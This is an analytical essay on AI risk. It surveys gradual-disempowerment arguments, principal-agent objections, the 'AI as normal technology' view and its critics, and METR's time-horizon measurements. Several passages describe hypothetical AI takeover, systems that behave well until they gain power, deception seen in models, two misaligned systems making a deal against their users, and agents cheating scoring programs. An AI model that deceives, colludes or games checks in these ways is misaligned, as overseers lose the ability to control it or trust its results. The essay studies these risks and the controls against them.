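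Katja Grace (2023) gives another reason to think that it might be easy for AI systems to deal with people. Grace says that ants could do plenty of useful work, in response to the common argument that advanced AI won't trade with us because we don't trade with ants. By Grace's rough estimate, a colony of a million could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for about $5 a day. We don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want, whereas AI can talk to us. But Grace grants that ants can do many things people can't, and that people may eventually have no skills that AI lacks.

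Other costs of employing people could rise as firms reorganise around AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) studies jobs that consist of several steps in a row. A person has to check the result when AI does a single step, but when AI does several in a row, the person needs to check only the last result. Suppose a person is better than AI at the middle step of three. Bringing them in breaks the chain and adds another check, so the firm may save money by letting AI do the middle step too. The paper proves that, depending on the neighbouring steps, this can be the cheapest arrangement however large the person's advantage is. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud for 80,000 Hours, described a more extreme case. In an office where AI systems work at their own speed, a person might slow everyone down and introduce errors that the AI systems had to fix. The person's contribution would then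 be negative, so even a very low wage would not make them worth hiring.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that a worker's exposure to automation will depend less on skill than on how easily someone can measure the results. In this account, pay for measurable work falls towards the cost of computing, while pay for work that is very hard to automate rises, but only until someone finds a way to measure that work. If this is right, the first stage of the argument is most convincing for jobs done on computers, where results are easy to check and nobody minds who produced them, and much less convincing for nurses, plumbers and priests.

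### From lost work to lost control

If AI did nearly all the work, people might simply be rich and idle. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give six claims to explain why they could lose control instead:

1. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on their side partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need human labour and thought.
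3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence will weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

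Most of the argument rests on the second claim. Duvenaud says Western states have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries because they needed them, and because freedom and private property were the best recipe for growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says. A coup also depends on people today, because the plotters have to persuade many soldiers, any of whom may refuse. With a robot army, they might need only the few people who administer its computers. Carlini makes a similar point about dictators, who now have to keep perhaps 10% or 20% of the population happy to stay in power. If AI did the policing and the accounts, they could stay in power with the support of far fewer people.

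History only partly supports this. Slave owners needed their slaves and treated them abominably. Being needed gives people power only if they can withhold their work. Modern states also support many people who will never work again, so need can't be the only reason governments behave decently. It could still be an important one, and Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate it because they have never seen a society that didn't need its people.

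Clickbait is an example of how the fourth claim might work. Viewers regret the time they spend on it, and the people who make it know what they are doing, but anyone who makes something more worthwhile gets fewer views. Duvenaud points out that giving each of these people an obedient AI wouldn't change what the market rewards.

On the fifth claim, Duvenaud imagines a country where most people live on a payment from the state. Groups can get ahead only by campaigning for a larger share, so politics becomes a full-time struggle and the government has a reason to shut its citizens out. Culture might not correct this. In the past, groups with self-destructive ideas tended to lose out to others. Duvenaud mentions the Cathars, a Christian sect that rejected violence and sex and has died out. But if AI systems do the work and create much of the culture, a society could adopt ideas that are terrible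 for people without becoming weaker.

The sixth claim may take much longer to come true. Duvenaud thinks people might first enjoy a long period of luxury while the machine economy grows around them. The danger comes when land or energy runs short, and an acre that supports one family could run millions of artificial minds. Wiblin objected that the Earth is a tiny part of the solar system, so AI systems could easily leave people a share of it. Duvenaud asked who would make that promise. He compared people to monkeys living beside a growing city, who may be safe if a single government decides to protect their forest, but without one will eventually have a neighbor who wants more room.

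The loss also has to be permanent, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes to mean that people have no realistic way to get their influence back. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Mass unemployment might interrupt that progress, since people who lose their wages buy less, and angry voters may elect a government that shuts down data centres. The argument therefore has to show that people would fail to react over many years, or that their reactions wouldn't work. Duvenaud suspects that in practice a slow loss of influence would end in a sudden one, such as a coup, which would leave much less time to react.

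### Whether unemployment and extinction are one problem

In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (2026), Grace argues that people who worry about AI taking jobs but regard extinction as science fiction are usually looking at the same problem as people who worry about extinction but hardly care about jobs. Grace's argument for extinction has three premises: people will make AI that does everything better than humans, turn it into independent agents that pursue their own goals, and fail to give those agents the right goals. The agents' goals will then prevail. This might happen through one attack, but people normally get what they want by earning wages, investing, persuading others and taking part in politics, and AI could beat them at all of these.

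If AI beat people only at earning wages, Grace thinks the result would be an excruciating upheaval but probably not extinction. But it is hard to believe that AI could make everyone unemployable without also outdoing them at persuasion or political strategy. Mass unemployment would therefore be the most visible part of a general loss of power. Grace compares asking whether someone fears unemployment or loss of power more to asking whether drivers wear seatbelts to avoid going through the windscreen or to avoid dying.

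Retired people are a possible counterexample. They earn no wages, but they vote and own houses, and politicians compete for their support. In a discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 essay by the researcher Tom Davidson, a defender of the gradual view replied that old people's influence mostly wanes well before they die. That seems truer of their influence on culture than on elections. A better reply is that retired people live in societies where most adults work and expect to retire one day. They show that a minority can keep its influence without working, but nobody knows whether everyone could.

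Grace's third premise is about misalignment. Unemployment could happen without extinction, Grace says, if people built AI that cared about them in the right way. Unemployment and extinction are therefore the same problem only if AI has the wrong goals. Extinction could also come first, if a very capable system killed everyone before employers had replaced human workers.

Carlini also places job losses and extinction on one spectrum, but thinks extinction is less likely and would come later. In March 2025, Carlini forecast at least a 10% chance that US unemployment would exceed 10% within five years if nobody intervened. Even if mass unemployment would usually come before extinction, most societies with mass unemployment might still avoid extinction. Carlini hopes that policies against the nearer harms would help prevent the later ones, but admits that this depends on AI improving slowly enough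 for people to respond.

### Whether cleverer agents are worse for their owners

People already hand important work to others who understand it better than they do. Economists study this as the principal-agent problem. A principal pays an agent to do something, but can't see everything the agent knows and does. The agent may be able to exploit this to earn more than the job would otherwise pay. Economists call the extra an agency rent.

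The economist Robin Hanson used this research in 2019 to argue against a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or a low number of complaints, until people have lost any real influence over society. Hanson's reply, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, also challenges later arguments that people will lose out by delegating to AI. Hanson says economists have found that many things make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions and noisy results, but that greater intelligence isn't one of them. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents, and even then principals lose only modest amounts. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing ministers to manage the kingdom, and suspects the child would be better off with more capable ones. Hanson thinks that anyone who says AI is different has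 to show why.

English history has examples on both sides. Edward V was twelve when his uncle and protector, Richard, took the throne from him in 1483, and it would hardly have helped Edward if Richard had been more capable. But Henry III was nine when he became king in 1216, and he kept the throne largely because his regent, William Marshal, was both able and loyal. Whether a capable minister helps or harms a king depends on what the minister wants, so Hanson's example doesn't remove the need to align AI.

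Davidson and Alexis Carlier answered Hanson in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). After searching widely and asking several specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out catastrophic surprises. Small changes in the models' assumptions can also change their results. In the comments, Hanson replied that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do. He argued that if the models were missing something large, economists would have had every reason to improve them, so people who think such a gap matters for AI should build models that show it.

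Most of these models also assume that someone can enforce the contract. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, Stuart Armstrong argued that we can't count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents. Carlier and Davidson partly agree with Hanson on this point, arguing that people who couldn't enforce contracts with AI systems would soon notice and stop using them. This is a good answer when an AI system robs its own user, but not when it serves its user at everyone else's expense, because competition then rewards the firm that keeps using it.

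Christiano said that the scenario didn't need unusually large agency rents. AI systems could earn ordinary ones and gradually build up influence. Suppose they held 1% of all wealth, and the ratio of their wealth to people's wealth grew by 5% a year. They would own half of everything after about 94 years, without any large fraud. Hanson's original post had granted that AI systems that earn and save could eventually control most capital, and called this a well-known concern separate from Christiano's. Hanson's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that delegation must be disastrous for each owner, but it does little to rule out a slow transfer of wealth, which depends on whether AI systems can keep what they earn.

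### Whether owning the machines would be enough

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI systems probably couldn't keep much of the income they produce. If they earn no wages, all of that income goes to their owners. If they earn wages, competition could push those wages down to the cost of the computing power they run on, because companies can easily make more copies. If they earn more than that, governments can tax the income at over 50% and give the money to people. Superhuman AI could also invest people's savings for them. Davidson expects a small group of people to end up with most of the wealth, which is bad for everyone else but isn't the same as humanity losing control.

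Defenders of the gradual view replied in the comments that owners depend on the state to protect their property. They argued that losing it would be worse than it is now, because a worker who loses their savings can start again, but someone who can't work may starve. They also said that ordinary people in the United States and Canada mostly had no legal way to invest in Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI at the time, so good advice wouldn't have helped them share in the profits. One defender rejected the idea that competition would stop AI systems from saving, because the same reasoning would imply that companies can never grow.

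These replies support Davidson's prediction about inequality better than they support the claim that AI would become the owner. A commenter pointed out that restrictions on investing would limit AI systems at least as much as they would limit people with AI advisers. The comparison with companies is stronger, because some companies earn lasting profits in competitive markets, and AI systems that control such companies might keep more than the systems need to operate.

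Ownership may also become a formality. Duvenaud compares people in an AI economy to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had all the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings are another example, since British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, although he has little say in how the government spends them. But a commenter on Davidson's essay objected that kings didn't lose their power peacefully. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later British kings gave up power partly because they knew about those executions. If that is the right comparison, owners would lose control through something like a violent takeover, and the argument that they would lose it gradually would depend partly on the takeover argument.

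Gains from trade wouldn't protect anyone's property either. *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that the principle of comparative advantage only compares trading with having no dealings at all, so a much stronger party might still gain more by stealing than by trading.

### How much of this needs misaligned AI

An employer can replace workers with AI that does exactly what the employer wants, so the first stage of the argument doesn't require misalignment. The next step, in which most people lose influence to the few who own AI or control governments, doesn't require it either. Obedient AI might even make that step easier, because it would follow an order to fire on a crowd, which a police officer can refuse.

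The dispute is about whether those few would lose control too. Davidson doubts it, because the dozens of people who run the leading companies and states could ask truthful AI systems where things were heading and then agree to stop. He thinks all humans could lose power even with aligned AI, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. If a few people did keep control, humanity wouldn't count as disempowered, though the outcome might still destroy most of the future's potential.

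Kulveit replied that institutions would align their AI systems with the institution itself, and that the person nominally in charge of a state or large company often serves it more than they control it. Government AI that was loyal to the government as a whole might leave human officials merely approving its decisions. This AI isn't misaligned by the usual definition, since it does what its designers intended. Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals, or why AI that served the state wouldn't protect the state's people. The answer depends on whether anyone still has the authority to change those goals and whether they would want to while a rival state was catching up.

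Davidson also tried to build the best case for the other side. In one version, which depends on misalignment, around 20 companies compete to sell AI systems that don't seek power but have worthless aims of their own. People have to use the systems to keep up with their rivals, and more than 99% of what the systems produce goes to those aims. People then adopt beliefs that make this seem acceptable. In the version without misalignment, companies could make truthful AI but don't sell it, because customers prefer flattery and the truth makes the companies look bad, so nobody gets a clear warning. Davidson found this more convincing than expected, but still thought it unlikely, because people have to be able to trust AI on matters they can check, and the companies' own employees would want honest advice.

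Davidson's doubts are reasonable, but they assume that leaders want the truth and will act on it. One of the paper's defenders pointed out that political leaders regularly choose bad advisers today. Another suggested that an owner might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting AI do what it liked with the estate afterwards. Every human owner could lose control this way, even if each chose freely and every AI system kept its agreement.

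### Whether the law could require human decisions

A government could forbid AI from making certain decisions, no matter how much better or cheaper it was than people. Governments have overruled employers before, as when they banned factory owners from hiring children. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, the blogger jesswhittles suggests asking which jobs in politics, the economy and infrastructure people would have to keep for humanity as a whole to retain power. This is a different goal from protecting workers' incomes, since a basic income could give everyone enough to live on and still leave them with no say in anything important.

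Requiring a human decision doesn't ensure that a human really decides. Suppose the law says that a judge must sign every ruling, but an AI system writes the rulings and the judge has four minutes to read each one. The judge will sign nearly all of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns about this situation, in which people keep their formal authority but lose their real influence. An effective law would have to give judges enough time and training to disagree, and protect those who did.

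As machines improve, such laws would also put states that give people a meaningful role at a disadvantage against states that don't. Duvenaud expects that once machines are better at surgery, putting a human surgeon in charge will look as irresponsible as letting a child operate. Davidson goes further and says it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to aligned AI, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Handing over decisions seems right for surgery, and a patient who chooses a robot surgeon doesn't give up any control over the government. The case for human decisions is much stronger for commanding armies, making laws and changing the goals of AI systems, because mistakes there could leave people unable to correct later ones.

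Competition between states is harder to deal with, because one country can't legislate for its rivals. Davidson is fairly hopeful because only a few states and companies lead in AI, they deal with one another repeatedly, and the problem would develop slowly enough for them to study it and respond. But a defender of the gradual view replied that the parties to an agreement also have to divide the gains from it, and there may be no obviously fair way to do so. Davidson's own best case for the other side adds that one country's AI would have to inspect the training data and code of another country's AI to check that it would keep a promise, and the second country might refuse for fear of spying.

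Duvenaud thinks a good outcome probably requires strong global coordination, though this is frightening too, since a bad world government might be impossible to remove. People have a lot of influence now but are poor at coordinating. AI may make coordination much easier, but by then people may have less influence over what gets agreed. Laws that reserve decisions for people would therefore be easiest to pass while employers, governments and armies still need people.

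## The view that AI will spread slowly and stay under human control

Both arguments for catastrophe assume that AI systems will gain a great deal of power, either by taking it or because people hand it over. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent this by fairly ordinary means and will probably have decades to do it. They argued this in their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which they meant partly as a prediction and partly as advice.

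The word "normal" has misled many readers. Electricity and the internet are normal technologies in this sense, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) were puzzled that people had become more sympathetic to their view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed. They had predicted that AI's effects would be slow even if progress was fast, not that progress would stall, so the strength of a new model shouldn't change how many people agree with them. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML, Narayanan (2026) put AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution and said, "We're not AI skeptics." AI's recent proofs of famous conjectures therefore don't refute the view by themselves.

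### Four stages, and why the last is slow

Narayanan's keynote divides the route from the laboratory to the economy into four stages, with software as the example:

1. **Methods.** Researchers make models more capable, as they are now doing very quickly.
2. **Products.** Companies turn the models into something people can use. Programmers work with coding agents, because a bare language model wouldn't be much help.
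3. **Early adoption.** Users find out what the products are good for. Many programmers began with "vibe coding", in which they let the AI write a program and hardly looked at the result, and then developed more careful methods for serious work.
4. **Adaptation.** Firms, industries and laws change to suit the technology.

Narayanan thinks the fourth stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software. He speculates that if agents could write programs of ten million lines without serious bugs, it would make little sense for billions of people to share one program, since every team could have its own, and there might be no need for software companies. No AI company could bring this about just by releasing a better model, because customers, firms and workers would all have to change how they deal with one another.

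The earlier stages can be slow too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, and by then the doctor didn't need a warning. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, such as which defendants might reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

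AI systems may also need experience that they can't get quickly. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved in a similar way, with better driving producing better data, but this took more than two decades because developers couldn't let cars that drove badly learn on public roads. Much of the knowledge in an organisation isn't written down, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have to learn from experience in every industry, and for complex work perhaps in every firm.

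They also warn against judging AI's spread by the number of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. These figures are old, and far more people use AI now, but having a tool is still different from reorganising work around it. A talk to historians, published in the newsletter How to Think About Technology in November 2026, called people's adoption of generative AI "boring even".

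### What happened when factories got electricity

Before electricity, a factory had one large steam engine, and gears and belts carried its power to the machines, which had to stand where the belts could reach them. When electricity became available, owners replaced the steam engine with electric power but left the rest of the factory unchanged, and they gained very little.

The gains came when people realised that they could now send power wherever they needed it, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work and run a production line. This required different buildings, gave workers more autonomy, and meant firms had to hire and train them differently. No one knew in advance how to do this, so factories in many industries had to experiment. The economic historian Paul David found that the benefits did not show up clearly in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison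 opened his first central generating station.

Narayanan thinks people who describe AI agents as "drop-in replacements" for workers are making the same mistake as the factory owners. The electric utilities didn't work out how to rearrange factories, and he doesn't expect AI companies to work out how to reorganize other businesses.

The main reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, which also produced AI 2027. Scott Alexander and his colleagues argue that AI fits into existing work because it is so general and in some ways so much like a person. A lawyer can consult it like a paralegal, without reorganizing the office. They cite one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Much of this use bypassed the hospitals and law firms.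 They think Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious institutions, whereas the most aggressive users will determine how fast AI spreads.

Narayanan and Kapoor read the evidence on doctors very differently. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but for tasks that included transcribing their notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap between this 12% and the 76% may arise because "clinical decisions" covers many small questions that a doctor wouldn't call a second opinion. Neither figure shows doctors letting AI decide. Together, I think they are good evidence that early adoption can be very fast, which the four-stage account allows, but weak evidence about how long adaptation will take.

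A more basic reason to doubt the comparison with electricity is that the electric motor replaced one kind of effort and left people to supply the judgement, including judgement about how to use motors. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can come to cover the full range of human abilities, including managing other AI systems. The blogger also suggests paying people to record themselves doing a job and training the next model on the recordings, so that AI might acquire unwritten knowledge. If AI did gain general judgement, it could help to redesign the workplace, whereas people spent much of the 40 years working out the redesign for electricity themselves. Laws and distrustful customers would still slow things down, but we can't infer from the history of electricity how long adaptation takes when the new technology can do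 some of the adapting.

### Why they separate intelligence from power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate pays too much attention to intelligence. They focus instead on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors but vastly more powerful, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so a better AI system also makes its users more capable. They therefore think AI acting alone should be compared with people using AI. Narayanan was still defending this view in October 2026, in The Ezra Klein Show interview *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

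The distinction between capability and power matters for how one would try to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose growing capability gives AI systems more power, and people lose control as a result. Those who fear superintelligence mostly expect a capable enough system to gain power whatever people do, so they try to ensure it would use that power well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining that power. This is a direct answer to Dung's first premise, since whether a system would win a conflict depends on what it has access to as well as how intelligent it is.

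Chess poses a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because a person working with a chess program can now hardly do better than play whatever move it recommends. They say chess is unusual because it rewards very fast calculation and most work doesn't. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that much of the error in such tasks is unavoidable and that people are already close to the limit.

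The AI Futures Project saw no reason why the limit on forecasting skill should be at the current human level. In 1980, professional pundits might have seemed as good as forecasters could get, but researchers later found "superforecasters" who beat them, and then ways of combining forecasts that did better still. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had never meant a fixed or biological limit, since better polls and tools improve everyone's forecasts. The best AI forecasters have since drawn roughly level with professionals, which doesn't refute the prediction, though a clear AI lead would.

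Another difficulty is that people using AI are more powerful than AI alone only if the AI is on their side. In the worse ending of AI 2027, the United States and China each rely on a misaligned system for protection against the other, and the two systems make a deal with each other. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need some way to keep people safe from the AI they use.

### Control without alignment

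They think this is possible without solving alignment, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they write that "it doesn't even seem particularly hard". Most of the methods they propose come from cybersecurity and the engineering of dangerous machinery.

Suppose a company uses an AI system to pay its suppliers. The company could train the system so that it would never try to use the money for anything else, but it could also take precautions that would limit the damage whatever the system's goals were. It could follow the principle of "least privilege" and give the system access to a single account with a modest balance. Software could flag unusual payments for a person to look at, and a circuit breaker could stop all payments if the daily total got too high. The bank could hold each payment for a day so that someone could cancel it. The company could also audit the system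 before using it and every few months afterwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that having a person approve every action would work, because either the approval would become a formality or a company that required it would lose business to a less careful rival. They expect people to spend a growing share of their work specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them, much as factory workers now supervise machines.

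They also expect companies to want to keep AI under control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Among self-driving car companies, for example, Waymo was cautious and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media went differently, because it is easy to see whose car hit someone but very hard to show that a recommendation algorithm has harmed a society.

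Market pressure evidently doesn't always punish failures of control, even spectacular ones. The AI Futures Project gives the example of Grok, the social network X's chatbot, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update in July 2025. X took it down briefly, and afterwards millions of people went back to asking it questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody would give much power to a system that takes its instructions too literally, like the imaginary AI that turns the whole world into paperclips. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would fail early tests and be sent for repair long before anyone trusted it with a factory. This is persuasive for a stupid system, but a system that behaved well until it had enough power would pass the same tests. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models.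 They regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that engineers can examine the inside of a system and use other AI to help catch it.

The AI 2027 team agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is near human level, because they gain time. For much more capable systems, it borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided threats to computer security into Mossad (the Israeli intelligence service) and everybody else. A good password will keep out everybody else. Organisations that have to worry about Mossad also check whether their employees are loyal, which the team compares to alignment.

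The analogy assumes some of what is in dispute. Mossad already has money, staff and a state behind it, whereas an AI system starts with whatever people have given it. But spies do the most harm when their jobs give them access, and useful AI systems will need access too. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their essay, saying that much of it is secret and needs separate study. This is a large omission, because armies have some of the strongest reasons to give AI systems dangerous powers. The AI Futures Project notes that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in the summer of 2025.

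### Whether slow change is safe

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden takeoff. Their critics answer that a takeoff needn't be sudden. The AI Futures Project expects continuous progress that becomes extremely fast, and compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

The displacement argument doesn't require AI to spread quickly, since people could hand over control in 50 years instead of five. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan says that a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people is "already dystopian", whether or not the systems are aligned. He thinks that accepting this future as inevitable and hoping alignment will make it safe means being against safety. He and Kulveit's group have similar fears about where delegation could lead, but he is more hopeful that people can refuse to hand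 over control.

The reasons for hope are mostly historical. American meatpackers, steamboat operators and mine owners once competed by neglecting safety, and this largely stopped when regulation made them bear the costs. Competition between countries may be less dangerous than it looks, because a country that uses unsafe AI will have most of the accidents itself. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations.

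This works well for accidents but is less convincing for a gradual loss of influence, where there may be no accident to investigate and no company to fine. Decades of slow adoption would give governments more time to notice the problem and agree on limits than they have in the AI 2027 scenario, but would not guarantee that they do so.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor think no one can foresee most of AI's effects, so they want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb a shock and limit the harm. They would counter AI-written phishing emails, for instance, by improving spam filters, browsers and staff training. They don't think a model can be taught to refuse to write such emails reliably, because a phishing email may look just like a marketing email. They would guard against engineered diseases by screening orders for dangerous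 materials. They also favour research funding, whistleblower protection, compulsory accident reporting, and more technical experts in government.

They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which means restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, for example by licensing developers or banning the release of models that anyone can download and modify. They argue that:

- the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become more and more draconian;
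- if most of the economy relied on a few models, one flaw could affect everything, as when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s;
- defenders need powerful AI too, for instance to find weaknesses in their own software before attackers do;
- a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

Most of their programme would be sensible even if they were wrong about AI, but they admit that encouraging competition and the open release of models would not be. These measures would spread power more widely if AI is a normal technology, but would make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course.

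The AI Futures Project doubts that spreading a technology makes it easier for governments to respond to surprises. A government trying to cut off money to terrorists after an attack would rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The team also says it doesn't want to ban open models while leaving the big companies alone. A treaty that restrained the most advanced developers would reduce both the danger of misaligned AI and the concentration of power that worries Narayanan and Kapoor. If so, the choice between the two policies is less stark than their essay suggests.

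The two sides also disagree about how to treat a danger that might not exist. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements all but ruled out an impact. The AI Futures Project replies with a comparison to the first weeks of COVID-19, when some people dismissed a pandemic as speculative because the virus hadn't yet spread widely outside China. Uncertainty about whether something is dangerous is a poor reason to treat it as safe. Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite do that, since they want research and early-warning systems, but they would not accept drastic restrictions based on such a risk.

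### What the two sides agreed on

In July 2025 some people from both sides spent a two-day workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. The joint essay they published in Asterisk that November lists 11 points of agreement.

Both sides agree that AI will be normal until something close to strong AGI exists, partly because people whose tasks are taken over by AI can probably move to other tasks until then. Whatever AI can't yet do will also hold back the rest of the work. Strong AGI could do the new tasks too, so both sides agree that it would not be normal if it arrived within the decade. Narayanan and Kapoor thus accept much of theahura's point about what would follow if AI could do everything. But they deny that this is close, and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

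Since alignment is unsolved, both sides expect some AI systems to be misaligned in ways that tests don't catch. They therefore think people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. They also agree that current AI should have no autonomous control over critical systems, in which they include nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies and government decisions. The AI 2027 side adds in a footnote that it might make sense to hand over important decisions one day, after rigorous proof that the systems were safe. Narayanan and Kapoor seem more reluctant to hand over control, despite their reputation for complacency.

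The remaining dispute is mostly about what slows AI progress. AI 2027 argues that the main constraint is the limits of the systems themselves, and that once AI can do AI research, the other obstacles will be overcome. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main constraint is the outside world, where a system would have to learn from real use.

Part of this disagreement is about how much experience an AI system needs to learn a task. A reader of the joint essay asked whether Narayanan and Kapoor were assuming that AI would need 10,000 examples to learn to book complicated travel, and could never do it from ten. The AI Futures Project argues similarly that learning to drive doesn't have to take the two decades that self-driving cars needed, since teenagers learn in a few months, some of them after only ten or twenty hours at the wheel. A commenter on that reply objected that people may be born with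 much of what they need for driving, in the form of balance and reflexes that took a very long time to evolve. That seems a fair objection to the example, but it leaves open whether developers can give AI systems a similar head start in other kinds of work.

The AI Futures Project cares mainly about adoption by AI companies, governments and armies. An AI company doesn't have to persuade a hospital board before it uses its own model, and its staff already know how to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that improving a system's design can't remove obstacles outside it. A new drug still has to go through trials that often take 10 to 15 years, however clever its inventor. But many of these delays exist because responsible institutions choose to be careful. They would slow down a company trying to sell a medicine much more than they would slow down a system or person trying to do harm without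 asking permission.

### What would count against the view

Narayanan and Kapoor say that strong AGI within a decade of the joint essay would defeat their view. In a footnote to their guide, they also concede that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In his keynote, Narayanan likewise defends the framework "unless and until" there is some such break with the past, though he doesn't think self-improvement alone would put everyone out of work.

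The concession is honest, but it fits awkwardly with their claim that the speed of progress in the laboratory hardly matters. If all the important limits were outside the AI systems, self-improvement shouldn't threaten the view much more than any other advance. They presumably make the concession because they aren't certain the limits would hold. They also say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

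The normal-technology view could be tested soon. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%, while the researcher Ege Erdil puts it at about 20%. If an explosion produced AI more competent than any human expert, most of the normal-technology view would be wrong. If no explosion happened by then, that would be weaker evidence for the view, because both sides said in the joint essay that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. In the meantime, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest watching how quickly people adopt AI for work where mistakes have serious consequences.

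## Whether capability measurements support the forecasts

The argument for catastrophe starts from the claim that AI will exceed people at most valuable work. Those who expect this within a few years often point to a chart by METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. It plots the time horizons of leading models against their release dates and shows exponential growth since 2019. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling the chart the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit it with encouraging the campaign to slow AI development.

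### How METR measures a time horizon

The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), used 170 tasks, and METR later expanded the set to 228. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the measurement has four steps:

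1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. METR's staff look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring program.
3. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
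4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

For 29% of the tasks METR has no usable human times and relies on an expert's figure instead. The curve is a logistic one, which Nguyen and Fithian write as

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success and *t* is the time a person needs. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β determines how much the odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2 to the power α/β. On this curve, an agent with a 50% time horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.5 has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person an hour and three quarters.

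An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a 12-hour time horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every 12-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and sometimes completed the rest.

### How far the trend reaches

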